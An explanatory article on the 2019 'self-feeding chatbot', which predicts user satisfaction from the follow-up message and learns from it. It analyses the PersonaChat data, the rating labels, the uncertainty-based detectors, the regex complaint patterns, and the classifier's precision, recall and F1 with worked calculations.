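# Self-feeding chatbots: predicting satisfaction from the user's next message and learning from it

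## Chatbots trained on fixed conversations, and the idea of learning after deployment

A self-feeding chatbot extracts new training examples from its own conversations after deployment, once it has been released and people are talking to it. It judges each of its replies mainly by the user's next message, called the follow-up message. If that message suggests that the user liked the reply, the bot stores the message as an example of how a person carries on a conversation. If it suggests that the reply was bad, the bot asks the user what it should have said and stores the answer. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues proposed the idea under this name in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019) and built a small-talk system to test it. They presented the work that July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Florence.

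Developers at the time usually trained a chatbot to imitate people, using a large fixed collection of conversations. Good collections are expensive, and the conversations in them often differ from the ones the bot will later have. A deployed bot has most of its conversations after training. These are plentiful, cheap to collect and match the bot's actual use, but nobody has marked which parts of them are worth imitating.

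### A chatbot that picks its replies from a list

The 2019 bot did not compose sentences. It was a retrieval chatbot, which chooses each reply from a stock of existing ones. Two neural networks of the Transformer type do the work. One turns the context (here just the last two messages) into a vector, a list of numbers, and the other turns each candidate reply into a vector of the same length. The score of a candidate $y$ in a context $x$ is the dot product of the two vectors:

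$$s(x,y) = u(x)\cdot v(y) = \sum_k u_k(x)\,v_k(y)$$

If the context has the vector (2, 1), a candidate with the vector (1, 1) scores 3 and a candidate with the vector (−1, 2) scores 0, so the bot returns the first. The real vectors are much longer. Each training batch contains 128 contexts, each paired with the reply a person gave. Training adjusts both networks so that each context's own reply scores higher than the other 127 replies in the batch. In live conversation, the candidates are all 127,712 distinct human replies in the training data.

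The bot can only repeat what somebody once typed in a different conversation, and those people were playing many different characters. Hancock and colleagues print one conversation in which the bot introduces itself as Ray and, one message later, as Michael. The model is also tiny, with one or two layers. According to ParlAI's release page, *Self-feeding Chatbot*, training takes about ten minutes on a single graphics card.

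### PersonaChat

The fixed data came from PersonaChat, a collection of conversations between crowdworkers. In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) paired workers at random, gave each a short profile of at least five sentences ("I am an artist", "I have four children") and told them to chat naturally and get to know each other in character. Messages were at most 15 words long. Hancock and colleagues used a version prepared by the organisers of ConvAI2, a 2018 chatbot competition. It has 131,438 training examples, 7,801 validation examples and 6,634 newly collected test examples.

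Each of the 131,438 human-human examples consists of a context and a reply from a conversation between two people. The original collection has 162,064 messages, and exactly 131,438 remain after removing those set aside for validation and testing. Every message in the training conversations therefore seems to serve once as the reply to imitate.

Hancock and colleagues removed the profiles because how a bot should use outside knowledge is a separate research problem. This makes the task harder. In a sample conversation from Zhang and colleagues, one speaker suddenly brings up Cheetos. A model that has read this speaker's profile, which mentions a fondness for Cheetos, has a much better chance of predicting that message than a model that sees only the chat. Scores without profiles are therefore not comparable with scores from systems that use them.

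### Scoring replies and scoring alarms

The measure for replies is hits@1/20, the share of test contexts in which the model ranks the true human reply first among 20 candidates. The other 19 are messages drawn at random from the same part of the data. Suppose the last message asks how old somebody's children are. The model scores a hit if it ranks the actual answer (four of them, aged 10 to 21) above 19 randomly drawn messages about jobs, dogs and pizza. If it does this in 45 contexts out of 100, its hits@1/20 is 45%, compared with 5% for random guessing.

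Hits@1/20 is easy to run and repeat, but it is only a rough measure of conversational quality. An acceptable reply counts as a miss if it isn't the one the original speaker typed. The test also offers only 20 candidates, while in live use the bot has to choose from 127,712. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) gives a stronger reason for caution. The team with by far the best hits@1/20, at 80.7%, came second in the human evaluation, and the team that won it had scored 17.1%. The measure is presumably a better guide for comparing versions of the same model trained on different data, as Hancock and colleagues did.

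A self-feeding chatbot also has to detect its bad replies, and this ability is measured differently. For example, if 40 out of 100 replies are bad, a detector might flag 30 replies and be right about 24 of them.

- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 24/30, or 0.80.
- Recall is the share of bad replies that the detector catches: 24/40, or 0.60.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$: here 0.96/1.40, or about 0.69.

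An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing how common bad replies are. In this example, 40% of replies are bad, so a detector that flags every reply has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.57, even though it doesn't distinguish good replies from bad ones.

Dinan and colleagues also report an F1, but theirs measures the word overlap between the bot's reply and the true one. It was a poor guide to the quality of a reply, since a bot that always replied "i am you to do and your is like" beat every entrant on it. Below, F1 always refers to alarms.

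### Why the bot cannot just learn from its own logs

Training a chatbot on everything it said can reinforce its bad replies. In one logged conversation, a user asks whether the bot prefers the beach or the woods for a picnic, and the bot answers that it is going to the doctor about its knees. If the developers store that exchange as a correct example, the next round of training raises the score of the doctor sentence for questions about picnics, and the bot becomes more likely to say it again. Nothing in the procedure lowers that score, since the bot always replies with the candidate it already scores highest. A bad reply also affects the rest of the conversation, because the user starts asking about the knees or what the bot means, and the log becomes less like the conversations the bot is supposed to learn from. Hancock and colleagues tried using the bot's own replies as training targets,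 and accuracy fell.

The information therefore has to come from the user, the only other party in the conversation. Earlier systems mostly asked users to give each reply a number (a scalar reward, in reinforcement learning terms) or to write a correction that followed a template. Paid annotators will tolerate this, but Hancock and colleagues thought it an unnatural chore for people chatting for free. They pointed out that people can ask for and give feedback in ordinary words.

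They also objected to bots that ask for help whenever they are unsure what to say next. They argued that a bad model will also be bad at knowing when it is doing badly, and likened this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, a finding in psychology that people with little skill tend to overrate themselves. The user's follow-up message does not depend on the bot's confidence. However, the appeal to ordinary words applies only to deployment, because the model that judges satisfaction had learned beforehand from crowdworkers' numerical ratings.

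### Earlier attempts

Jason Weston, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, had been working on learning from verbal feedback for some years. In *Dialog-based Language Learning*, Weston (2016) trained a model to answer questions about films and very simple stories, using dialogues in which a scripted teacher commented on the answers. In a technique called forward prediction, the model learns to predict the teacher's comment. To predict reliably whether the teacher will accept "kitchen" as the answer to "Where is Mary?", the model needs some information about where Mary is, so learning to predict comments also improves its answers. Without numerical rewards, forward prediction reached 98 to 100% accuracy on the story questions, against 20 to 29% for a method that imitates only rewarded answers.

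The setting was simple. Every question had a known answer, and the teacher's verdicts came from a dozen stock phrases. A preset policy produced the answers the teacher commented on, so the model never received feedback on its own mistakes. In one variant, which is very similar to the 2019 system, the learner asks for help after a wrong answer and the teacher supplies the right one. Forward prediction alone scored only 15 to 23% on the stories in this variant, which Weston attributed to the extra turn between the question and the correction.

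Li, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, removed two of these limits. Their bot learned from comments on its own answers, and in the main test crowdworkers wrote the comments freely. A bot trained on 1,000 film questions answered 33.3% of the test questions correctly. Combining the original training with forward prediction on comments about 10,000 more answers raised this to 43.1%, again without numerical rewards. But the crowdworkers saw the correct answer before they commented. People making small talk aren't shown a correct reply, and usually there isn't a single one. The simulations also showed a risk for any bot that retrains on its own conversations. Once the bot was answering nearly everything correctly, it received hardly any negative comments, and after the next round of training its accuracy fell from 100% to 30%. Balancing the kinds of comment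 in the training data fixed this.

A companion paper, *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016), studied when a bot should ask for help. The bot gained one point for a correct final answer, lost one for a wrong answer, and had a set penalty deducted for each question to the teacher. It learned to ask less as the penalty increased, and a well-informed bot stopped asking sooner than a less informed one. The task was again film trivia, and training relied on the sort of numerical reward that Hancock and colleagues wanted to avoid.

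Outside question answering, Hashimoto and Sassano studied voice-assistant logs covering small talk, web search and weather in *Detecting Absurd Conversations from Intelligent Assistant Logs by Exploiting User Feedback Utterances* (2018). They used reactions such as "great!" or "what are you talking about?" to train a classifier that sorts conversations into absurd and comprehensible. Because reactions are ambiguous (a user may say "don't be silly!" to a joke that worked), they added a second classifier to weigh how clearly a reaction indicates absurdity. Their method detects absurd conversations but does not feed anything back into the assistant.

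### The loop, once around

Hancock and colleagues combined these ideas and applied them to small talk. Before deployment, they trained the retrieval model on human-human examples and also trained a satisfaction classifier. The classifier reads the bot's reply and the user's next message, then scores the user's satisfaction from 0 to 1. The picnic conversation shows what happens after deployment.

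The user asks about a picnic at the beach or in the woods, and the bot replies about the doctor and the knees. The user objects that this makes no sense. The classifier's score for this exchange falls below the satisfaction threshold, set at 0.5, so the bot asks what it should have said. The user answers that it could have chosen the beach or the woods. The bot stores this answer as a feedback example, paired with the context before the bad reply (the picnic question). It then thanks the user, clears its record of the conversation and asks for a new topic.

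The user brings up travel, and the bot says it wants to go to Paris and make clothes. The user replies that this is interesting and that they have never been to Paris. This time the predicted satisfaction score is above the threshold, so the bot continues without asking for feedback. The system can store the exchange as a human-bot example, with the user's message as the reply to imitate and the conversation up to and including the bot's line about Paris as the context.

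From time to time the developers retrain the model on everything collected so far. Nobody inspects or cleans the new examples first. For the main experiments Hancock and colleagues had these training data:

| Examples | Input | What the model learns to predict | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-human | Context from a chat between two people | The other person's reply | 131,438 |
| Human-bot | Context from a chat with the bot | The user's message | 60,000 |
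| Feedback | Context before a bad reply | The user's answer to the feedback request | 60,000 |
| Satisfaction | The bot's reply and the follow-up message | Whether the user is satisfied | 1,000 |

The retrieval model is trained on the first three rows together. A marker in front of the feedback answers distinguishes them from normal replies. Predicting the feedback applies Weston's forward prediction in a new setting. The satisfaction classifier is a separate network trained only on the last row.

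### A simulated deployment

For the 2019 results, Hancock and colleagues simulated deployment on a crowdsourcing platform rather than releasing a bot to the public. They asked paid workers to talk to the bot as they would to a person they had just met. They collected 40,000 feedback examples with a bot trained on 20,000 human-human examples and the 1,000 satisfaction examples. They did the periodic retraining only once, using half of the feedback examples, and then collected 20,000 more. For the main comparisons, they trained new models on various mixtures of the stored data.

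Some workers wrote poor replies, misunderstood the instructions or treated the bot as a search engine, and the researchers kept all of this data on the assumption that real users would produce similar noise. ConvAI2 gives some reason to doubt this. Its organisers had volunteers talk to the competing bots over Facebook Messenger and Telegram. According to Dinan and colleagues, so many of the conversations were senseless, offensive or contrary to the instructions that the organisers discounted the results altogether. The volunteers also tended to rate the bots lower than paid workers did. A self-feeding chatbot depends on the user's patience more than most chatbots do, because it needs people to stay after a bad reply and explain what would have been better. In the 17,250 ten-turn conversations that produced the first batch of feedback, workers answered more than two such requests per conversation,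 and they were paid to do it.

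## How users' ratings became a satisfaction label

The bot uses a predicted satisfaction score to decide whether to carry on or ask for feedback. The satisfaction classifier learned to predict this score from pairs $(x, s)$, where $x$ is a piece of conversation ending with the user's follow-up message and $s$ is a number from 0 (dissatisfied) to 1 (satisfied). Hancock and colleagues included the follow-up message because it is hard to tell from the bot's reply alone whether the user will like it, and much easier once the user has written something like "What are you talking about?"

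The retrieval model uses the same $x$ to pick the bot's next reply. Each time the user writes, the system therefore uses the same two messages to judge the bot's last reply and choose its next one.

### Grading the bot during the chat

To obtain the labels, Hancock and colleagues trained a bot on 20,000 human-human examples and had crowdworkers chat with it. At the end of each message, the worker had to rate the bot's last reply from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). This gave 2,500 examples, which they split into 1,000 for training, 500 for validation and 1,000 for testing. They later collected another 40,000 training examples to see how much the extra data would help.

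The workers who chatted with the bot gave the ratings themselves, so nobody had to guess from a transcript how a user felt. But they wrote the message and gave the rating together, and someone about to give a 1 may be more likely to complain in writing than someone who is just chatting. Users of the deployed bot don't give ratings, so the classifier might receive fewer open complaints from them. The deployment conversations in the paper's appendix do contain many complaints ("you make no sense", "wrong answer"), although paid workers wrote those too.

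The rating also affected what the bot asked the worker next. In the appendix's six rated conversations, 11 of the 34 ratings are 1s. After every 1, the bot asks what it should have said. It then requests a new topic, except in two conversations that end with the worker's answer. It does neither after higher ratings. The keyword patterns the team had used earlier to spot complaints would have missed several of the workers' messages in these 11 cases, such as "no it's not", so the rating itself probably triggered the request for feedback.

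A worker who gave a 1 therefore had to think of a better reply and then usually a new topic, and neither message came with a rating. These messages didn't make the conversation longer, since all six conversations contain exactly ten messages from the worker. Bad conversations therefore produced fewer labels. The conversation with three 1s contains four ratings, and the one with no 1s contains nine. A worker who disliked explaining had a reason to give a 2 instead of a 1, while a worker who was tired of rating had a slight reason to give a 1. The logs don't show which mattered more.

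### From five ratings to two classes

Hancock and colleagues turned a rating of 1 into "dissatisfied" ($s=0$) and a rating of 3, 4 or 5 into "satisfied" ($s=1$). They discarded the 2s to separate the classes more clearly, "for a cleaner training set". Counting a 3 as "satisfied" makes the label generous. For example, one worker gave a 3 to a reply that consisted of the word "bacon" six times.

The 34 ratings in the appendix are mostly at the two ends of the scale: eleven 1s, three 2s, three 3s, three 4s and fourteen 5s. Without the 2s, 11 of the remaining 31 replies (35%) are in the dissatisfied class. The share in the test set seems to be similar, at about 38%, because a detector caught nearly every dissatisfied case and 38% of the cases it flagged were dissatisfied.

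Dropping the 2s makes the task easier. In these logs, it removes the replies that workers disliked without quite saying so, which are the hardest to classify from the follow-up message. All 11 messages that came with a rating of 1 object to the reply or express confusion ("huh?", "doesnt make sense"). Of the messages that came with a 2, two are ordinary questions, and "okay, i get it, you like sweets" is impatient at most.

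Suppose a detector flags exactly the 11 messages that object or express confusion. Its recall is 11/11, or 100%, with the 2s removed, but would be 11/14, or 79%, if the 2s counted as dissatisfied. Six conversations are too few to estimate the size of this effect in the full data, and Hancock and colleagues do not report how often workers gave a 2.

The classifier was trained without borderline replies but has to score them after deployment. Because the follow-up messages look like normal conversation, it will presumably score most of them as satisfied, and the bot will carry on.

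The paper doesn't specify whether the 1,000 test examples also exclude the 2s. Its reason for discarding them concerns only the training set, and the ParlAI release page lists data files for the dialogue and feedback examples but not for the ratings. However, precision and recall require every test case to belong to one of two classes, and the paper assigns a 2 to neither, so the researchers probably removed the 2s from the test set as well. If they did, the published accuracy is for distinguishing very bad replies from acceptable ones, and it would be lower on an unfiltered conversation.

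How well a classifier works depends on which ratings count as positive. In a side experiment, Hancock and colleagues tested whether a classifier could pick out the bot's very good replies. They treated replies rated 5 as positive and those rated 1 to 3 as negative, and discarded the 4s. With over 34,000 training examples, the best precision was 0.70, even though the classifier had to find only 10% of the very good replies, so at least three in ten of the replies it picked out were rated 3 or lower. The researchers think this is because users react to bad replies in a few similar ways, mostly by expressing confusion or asking for clarification, whereas their reactions to very good replies look like any other conversation between people.

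### What the classifier sees and what its score means

The classifier is a small Transformer. Hancock and colleagues got the best results when the classifier had its own parameters and the retrieval model used one set for both normal replies and feedback. Each word is input as a 300-number vector from fastText, a public library of word vectors. The Transformer has one or two layers, each with two attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another) and a feed-forward part only 32 units wide. The ready-made vectors probably help a lot with only 1,000 training examples, because words with similar uses start out with similar vectors and the model doesn't have to learn every way of expressing confusion from scratch.

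The Transformer turns the conversation into a vector $h(x)$, and a final linear layer reduces this to a single number. A linear layer can output any number, so something has to squeeze the result into the range from 0 to 1. The paper does not name the function, but the usual choice is the logistic function $\sigma$:

$$\hat{s} = \sigma\big(w\cdot h(x) + b\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

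Training minimises the cross-entropy between this prediction and the label:

$$L = -\,s\log\hat{s} \;-\; (1-s)\log(1-\hat{s})$$

Because the labels are all 0 or 1, the score estimates the probability that the user would have given at least a 3, assuming they would not have given a 2. Suppose the model gives the same score $\hat{s}$ to 100 training examples, and the worker was satisfied in 70 of them. The total loss is then $-70\log\hat{s}-30\log(1-\hat{s})$, which is smallest at $\hat{s}=0.7$. The score does not measure how pleased the user is, so a dull reply that everybody would rate 3 should get a higher score than a reply that most people would rate 5 and a few would rate 1. With the satisfaction threshold at 0.5, the bot asks for feedback when a 1 seems more likely than a rating of 3 or more.

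The classifier also has much less information than the workers had. They had taken part in the whole conversation, while the classifier's input is only the bot's last reply and the user's follow-up message. In eight of the 11 cases with a rating of 1, the bot had failed to respond to the user's previous message, and in two it had contradicted something it said earlier. Checking for these mistakes requires earlier messages, which the classifier doesn't get. For example, when a user asks what the bot wants for Christmas, the bot replies that it loves to bake cakes. The reply is fine by itself, so without the question, the classifier's only sign of a mistake is the user's follow-up, "what?"

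A longer history would let the classifier compare the reply with the question, but such a small model might not be able to make good use of it. Hancock and colleagues point out, when discussing very good replies, that recognising a suitable next message is what the bot is still learning to do. Reacting to "what?" requires much less understanding of conversation.

### What "satisfied" refers to

Some descriptions of the label do not match how the researchers collected it. Hancock and colleagues define the task as predicting whether the user is satisfied "with the quality of the current conversation", and ParlAI also describes the score as an estimate of satisfaction with the conversation, but the workers rated single replies. Elsewhere in the paper, Hancock and colleagues say that the method classifies the tone of the user's messages, and they compare this to sentiment classification (deciding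 whether a text is positive or negative). The keyword patterns from the early phase targeted complaints and signs of confusion.

The quality of a reply, satisfaction with the conversation, the tone of a message and the presence of a complaint often go together. A user who writes "that doesnt make sense" has probably received a bad reply, isn't enjoying the conversation and sounds annoyed. Other cases in the logs of Hancock and colleagues separate them:

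| What the bot did | The user's follow-up message | Rating | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked about baking when asked about Christmas | "what?" | 1 | Dissatisfied |
| Said again that it likes jazz | "do you play any instruments?" | 2 | Discarded |
| Listed sweets for the third time | "okay, i get it, you like sweets" | 2 | Discarded |
| Answered a question about music with lectures about space | "so you don't like to listen to music at all?" | 4 | Satisfied |
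| Said it was waiting for a hurricane | "oh im sorry. where do you live?" | 5 | Satisfied |
| Said it was watching *The Wizard of Oz* | "do you like to swim?" | 5 | Satisfied |

In this sample, a message's tone is a poor guide to the user's rating. "What?" is neither positive nor negative, but it came with the lowest rating. The message about the hurricane contains the word "sorry", but the user was expressing sympathy and gave the reply a 5. A sentiment classifier based on unpleasant words could get both wrong. The messages that came with a 1 all express confusion or objection, though some are polite.

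Whether a user complained did not always match how they rated the reply. The user who asked about instruments had just said that they play the trombone, but the bot ignored this and went on about jazz. The user answered with a friendly question and rated the reply 2. The user who asked whether the bot disliked music was clearly puzzled by the reply but rated it 4.

In the sweets conversation, the bot sent three messages in a row about cookies and cakes, and the user rated them 5, 3 and 2. The third is hardly a worse sentence than the second, but by then the bot had become repetitive. A rating meant for one reply therefore also reflects what came before it. The classifier can't detect the repetition because its input doesn't include the earlier messages.

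"Do you like to swim?" is the most ambiguous of these messages. The user drops the subject of films, which an outside reader might take for boredom, yet the rating is a 5. This user rated all nine replies in the conversation 4 or 5, including some rather flat ones ("i hike at the park"). They may have enjoyed the whole chat, or they may just be a lenient rater. The label doesn't show which, because a 5 from a worker who never gives less than 4 counts the same as a 5 from a strict one.

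The labels also stay the same after deployment, when there are no more ratings to learn from. Hancock and colleagues suggest that a future bot could sometimes ask "Did my last response make sense?" and use the answers as new satisfaction examples. The question would at least be natural in conversation, but it is narrower than the original rating. A response can make sense and still not satisfy the user, as when the user was tired of a third list of sweets.

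How much the ambiguity matters depends on how the system uses the score. When the system decides whether to store the user's message as a human-bot example, the score mainly has to filter out complaints, which are poor models for normal conversation. "Do you play any instruments?" is a good line for a chatbot to imitate, even if the user disliked the remark about jazz. When the system decides whether to ask for feedback, the score has to reflect the quality of the bot's reply. If the system treats the trombone player's friendly question as a sign of satisfaction, it won't ask what the bot should have said.

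## How accurately the classifier detects a bad reply

Hancock and colleagues judge replies by the user's reaction because, they argue, it is easier to recognise a mistake that has already happened than to avoid making it.

The classifier's drawback is that the user has to receive the bad reply first. A bot that asked for help whenever it was unsure what to say next could in principle prevent this, but only if it were least sure when it was about to make a mistake. Hancock and colleagues found that very often it isn't.

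### Asking when the bot is unsure

They tested two rules of this kind, both based on the model's confidence in its candidate replies. The paper does not define confidence, but the usual method converts the scores $s(x,y)$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{s(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{s(x,y')}}$$

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of the two highest-ranked candidates. One rule predicts a mistake when the top candidate has a low probability ($p_1<t$), and the other when the gap between the top two is small ($p_1-p_2<t$). Each rule has its own threshold $t$, separate from the satisfaction threshold.

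Suppose a user asks whether the bot likes seafood. "Yes, I love seafood!" and "Yuck, fish is gross." are both good replies. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30, both rules will probably predict a mistake, because the top probability is low and the gap is tiny. The rules can also miss a bad reply. If, after the picnic question, the model gives the sentence about the doctor a probability of 0.70 and the next candidate 0.10, neither rule is likely to predict a mistake.

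Low confidence can therefore mean either that the model can't identify a good reply or that several replies are good. In small talk, nearly every message allows many good replies. The bot's stock of 127,712 sentences presumably also contains near-copies of most of them, which split the probability further.

Work on question answering supports this explanation. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 questions with a single correct answer and 539 matching questions with several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." They tested how well 16 measures of uncertainty picked out the wrong answers of five language models, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. All 16 did worse on the questions with several correct answers. One measure, the probability that a model assigns to its own answer, is close to the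 low-top-score rule, and its score fell from 0.580 to 0.417.

A score of 0.417 is still well above chance, so having several correct answers weakened the signal but did not remove it. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) found a similar pattern with ambiguous questions in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. One of their examples is what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word, which could be an anagram or dyslexia. The error rate rose sharply with uncertainty on clear questions but changed little on ambiguous ones. They also cite earlier work in which uncertainty measures did hardly better than chance on ambiguous questions. Small talk probably resembles these ambiguous questions more than a question about the English Civil War does.

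### The test results

Hancock and colleagues compared the uncertainty rules with the satisfaction classifier and hand-written patterns for complaints. A positive case is a reply that the worker rated 1.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low top score | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Low top score, precision at least 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Small gap between the top two | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
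| Small gap, precision at least 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Six regular expressions | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Classifier, 1,000 training examples | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Classifier, 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Classifier, 5,000 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Classifier, 20,000 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Classifier, 40,000 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The table gives the highest F1 each method reached on the test set, so the researchers seem to have chosen the thresholds using the test labels. This inflates the scores of every method that has a threshold, though probably not by much, since each has only one number to adjust. The classifier in the deployed bot, with its threshold fixed at 0.5, may therefore have done slightly worse than its score in the table. The test also probably left out the replies rated 2, which are harder to classify.

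The small-gap rule's F1 of 0.55 is about what a bot would get by asking for feedback after every reply. The rule flagged every bad reply, with a precision of 0.38. Since it cannot have flagged more replies than there were, bad replies made up at most 38% of the test. At exactly 38%, a bot that always asks has an F1 of $2\times0.38/1.38$, or 0.55, and the low-top-score rule beats this by 0.01. If the share was 35%, as in the rated conversations in the appendix, always asking scores 0.52 and the rules do a little better by comparison.

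Both rules ended up flagging nearly every reply because they were tuned for F1. A detector that flags a random fraction $f$ of replies, of which a share $b$ are bad, has a precision of $b$ and a recall of $f$. Its F1 is $2bf/(b+f)$, which rises with $f$, so a detector with no information scores best by flagging every reply. In the rows where at least half of the alarms had to be right, each rule caught only 4% of the bad replies. Out of 1,000 replies with 380 bad ones, that means about 15 correct alarms and 15 false ones.

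The comparison is not quite fair to the uncertainty rules, because it uses one model's uncertainty to predict another model's mistakes. The workers rated a bot trained on 20,000 human-human examples, but the confidence scores came from the researchers' best model, trained on all 131,438. The stronger model may be confident because it has found a good reply to a message that the weaker bot answered badly. The paper doesn't include a test with the rated bot's own confidence scores, which would have shown more directly whether a bot's uncertainty predicts its own mistakes.

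### Hand-written patterns for complaints

Before they had a classifier, Hancock and colleagues used six regular expressions, which are search patterns for text, to trigger feedback requests. They based these on complaints they had seen in pilot studies. Three of them are:

- `i .*(?:said|asked|told).*`
- `u(m|h)+\W`
- `what.*you (?:mean|refer|talk).*\?`

In this notation, `.*` stands for any run of characters and `|` means "or". The first pattern matches "that's not what i asked". The second matches "um" or "uh" at the end of a word, as in "umm, what?" and "huh?". The third matches "what are you talking about?", but only with the question mark.

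When the six patterns flagged a reply as bad, they were right 91% of the time, and they caught 27% of the bad replies. They match five of the 11 messages in the appendix that came with a rating of 1, including "doesnt make sense" and "huh?". They miss "i did not ask that" because the first pattern requires "asked", and they miss "you already said that!" because the same pattern requires "i". None of the six matches a plain "what?", which accounts for three of the 11 messages. The second pattern could also raise a false alarm when a user mentions a museum or a favourite album.

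Most developers would prefer the patterns to asking for feedback after every reply, even though the patterns have a lower F1 (0.42 versus 0.55). A bot using the patterns would ask for feedback after fewer than 2 in 100 good replies, while a bot that always asks would do so after all of them and could hardly hold a conversation. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but annoying a user with an unnecessary request may be much worse than missing a complaint, especially when the developers have plenty of conversations to learn from.

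### More ratings, fewer false alarms

The classifier detects bad replies better than both the rules and the patterns, even with 1,000 training examples. It has nearly the precision of the patterns and three times their recall.

Increasing the ratings from 1,000 to 40,000 raised the F1 from 0.84 to 0.90, and half of that gain came from the first additional 1,000. Nearly all of it was in precision. For 1,000 replies, of which 380 are bad, the table implies these approximate numbers:

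| Training examples | Bad replies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61 | 61 |
| 2,000 | 61 | 39 |
| 5,000 | 68 | 20 |
| 20,000 | 61 | 13 |
| 40,000 | 61 | 13 |

Training on forty times as many ratings removed almost four fifths of the false alarms but didn't reduce the misses. A lower threshold would catch more of the bad replies but reduce precision, so recall could rise above 0.84. But the flat recall suggests that some workers gave a rating of 1 without writing anything that clearly showed their dissatisfaction. More training examples can't help the classifier detect dissatisfaction that doesn't show in the two messages it reads.

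The bot in the simulated deployment used the classifier with 1,000 examples, the least accurate of the five.

### How much the follow-up message contributes

The classifier had two advantages over the uncertainty rules. It could read the user's reaction, and it had learned from ratings, while the rules used ratings only to set a threshold. The table doesn't show how much each advantage contributed. Measuring that would require a classifier trained on the same ratings without the follow-up message.

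Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, later ran this comparison with a much larger classifier and a different set of chats. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the classifier's accuracy on good replies and its accuracy on bad replies, so guessing scores 50%. The classifier reached 74.5% when given the conversation and the bot's reply, and 95.8% when also given the user's next message.

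This is good evidence that the reaction carries information the reply doesn't. But in these chats, workers who disliked a reply had to explain in their next message what was wrong with it, so every bad reply was followed by a complaint. Shi and colleagues also tried both classifiers on 923 replies from BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot, whose users didn't have to object to bad replies. On these replies, adding the next message raised balanced accuracy only from 56.6% to 59.7%. The classifiers had no training on BlenderBot 3 conversations, which probably explains some of the drop, since even the one without the next message did far worse than before. The lack of training is a weaker explanation for why adding the message helped so little. That may be because many users don't object to bad replies, so their next messages contain less information about reply quality.

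The 74.5% also qualifies the original argument, because it shows that a model trained on ratings can foresee a fair number of bad replies. The poor results of the uncertainty rules therefore don't show that predicting mistakes is hopeless. Prediction still seems harder than detection after the fact, including with real users. *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot* (See and Manning, 2021) found that the dissatisfaction of unpaid Alexa users was relatively easy to detect once they had expressed it but difficult to predict beforehand.

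### When bad replies are rarer

Precision depends on how often the bot fails, so 0.84 applies only to a bot that fails about as often as the one in the test. Suppose again that the bot gives 1,000 replies, 380 bad and 620 good. The classifier with 1,000 training examples catches 84% of the bad ones, or 319. At a precision of 0.84, it must flag 380 replies in total, so the other 61 are good replies flagged by mistake, about 10% of the 620.

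Now suppose that the bot improves until only 10% of its replies are bad, and assume that the classifier still catches 84% of bad replies and flags 10% of good ones. Out of 1,000 replies, 100 are bad and 900 are good. The classifier catches 84 of the bad ones and flags about 88 of the good ones, so its precision drops to 84/172, or 0.49. In general, if $b$ is the share of bad replies, $R$ the recall and $a$ the share of good replies that the detector flags,

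$$\text{precision}=\frac{Rb}{Rb+a(1-b)}$$

The same calculation for other detectors and shares gives these precisions. Only the first column comes from the test.

| Detector | 38% bad | 20% bad | 10% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six regular expressions | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Classifier, 1,000 examples | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Classifier, 40,000 examples | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The extra 39,000 ratings add only 0.06 to the F1 in the test, but they make a much larger difference when 10% of replies are bad. In that case, the classifier trained without them makes one unnecessary apology for every justified one, while the classifier trained with them makes about one for every four.

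A share near 10% is plausible. See and Manning estimated that 11.6% of users' messages to their Alexa chatbot expressed dissatisfaction. In the ChatGPT conversations studied in *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026), 17.8% of user messages followed a reply that the user had marked as dissatisfying.

The assumption that the error rates stay the same is doubtful. A better bot makes subtler mistakes, and users may react to them less sharply than to a reply that is plainly off topic. Recall would then fall along with precision. The developers could lower the satisfaction threshold so that the bot asks for feedback only after the clearest complaints. Hancock and colleagues also mention using two thresholds, one for each type of example. The bot might, for instance, ask for feedback when predicted satisfaction is below 0.2, store the user's message when it is above 0.8,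 and do neither in between.

A false alarm briefly confuses the user and also ends the current topic, because every request for feedback changes the subject. As the chatbot improves and gives fewer bad replies, a growing share of its requests will interrupt good conversations unless someone also improves the classifier or adjusts the threshold.

### A complaint the classifier missed

In the six deployment conversations in the appendix, the bot used the smaller classifier and asked for feedback after 11 of the 12 open complaints it still had a chance to answer. One complaint it caught was "what are you talking about" without a question mark, which all six regular expressions would have missed. The bot didn't ask for feedback after any of the 11 friendly or neutral messages.

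The bot also asked for feedback once after a message that isn't obviously a complaint. A user asked about the bot's favourite type of art, the bot asked whether the pets were the user's own, and the user replied "no". The user then explained that they hadn't been talking about pets, so the request for feedback was justified. But a user happily discussing a neighbour's dogs could also answer "no" to that question. The classifier reads only the bot's question and the user's reply, so it would give both cases the same score.

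The classifier missed only one open complaint. A user asked how old the bot's children were, and the bot said it was thrilled to have air conditioning again. The user wrote "that has nothing to do with what i said", and the bot carried on, saying that it prefers its hair straight and uses a flat iron. The first regular expression would have caught this complaint because the complaint contains "i said". In the rated conversations, another worker used the same words and gave the reply a 1, but that example may be in the validation or test data rather than among the classifier's 1,000 training examples.

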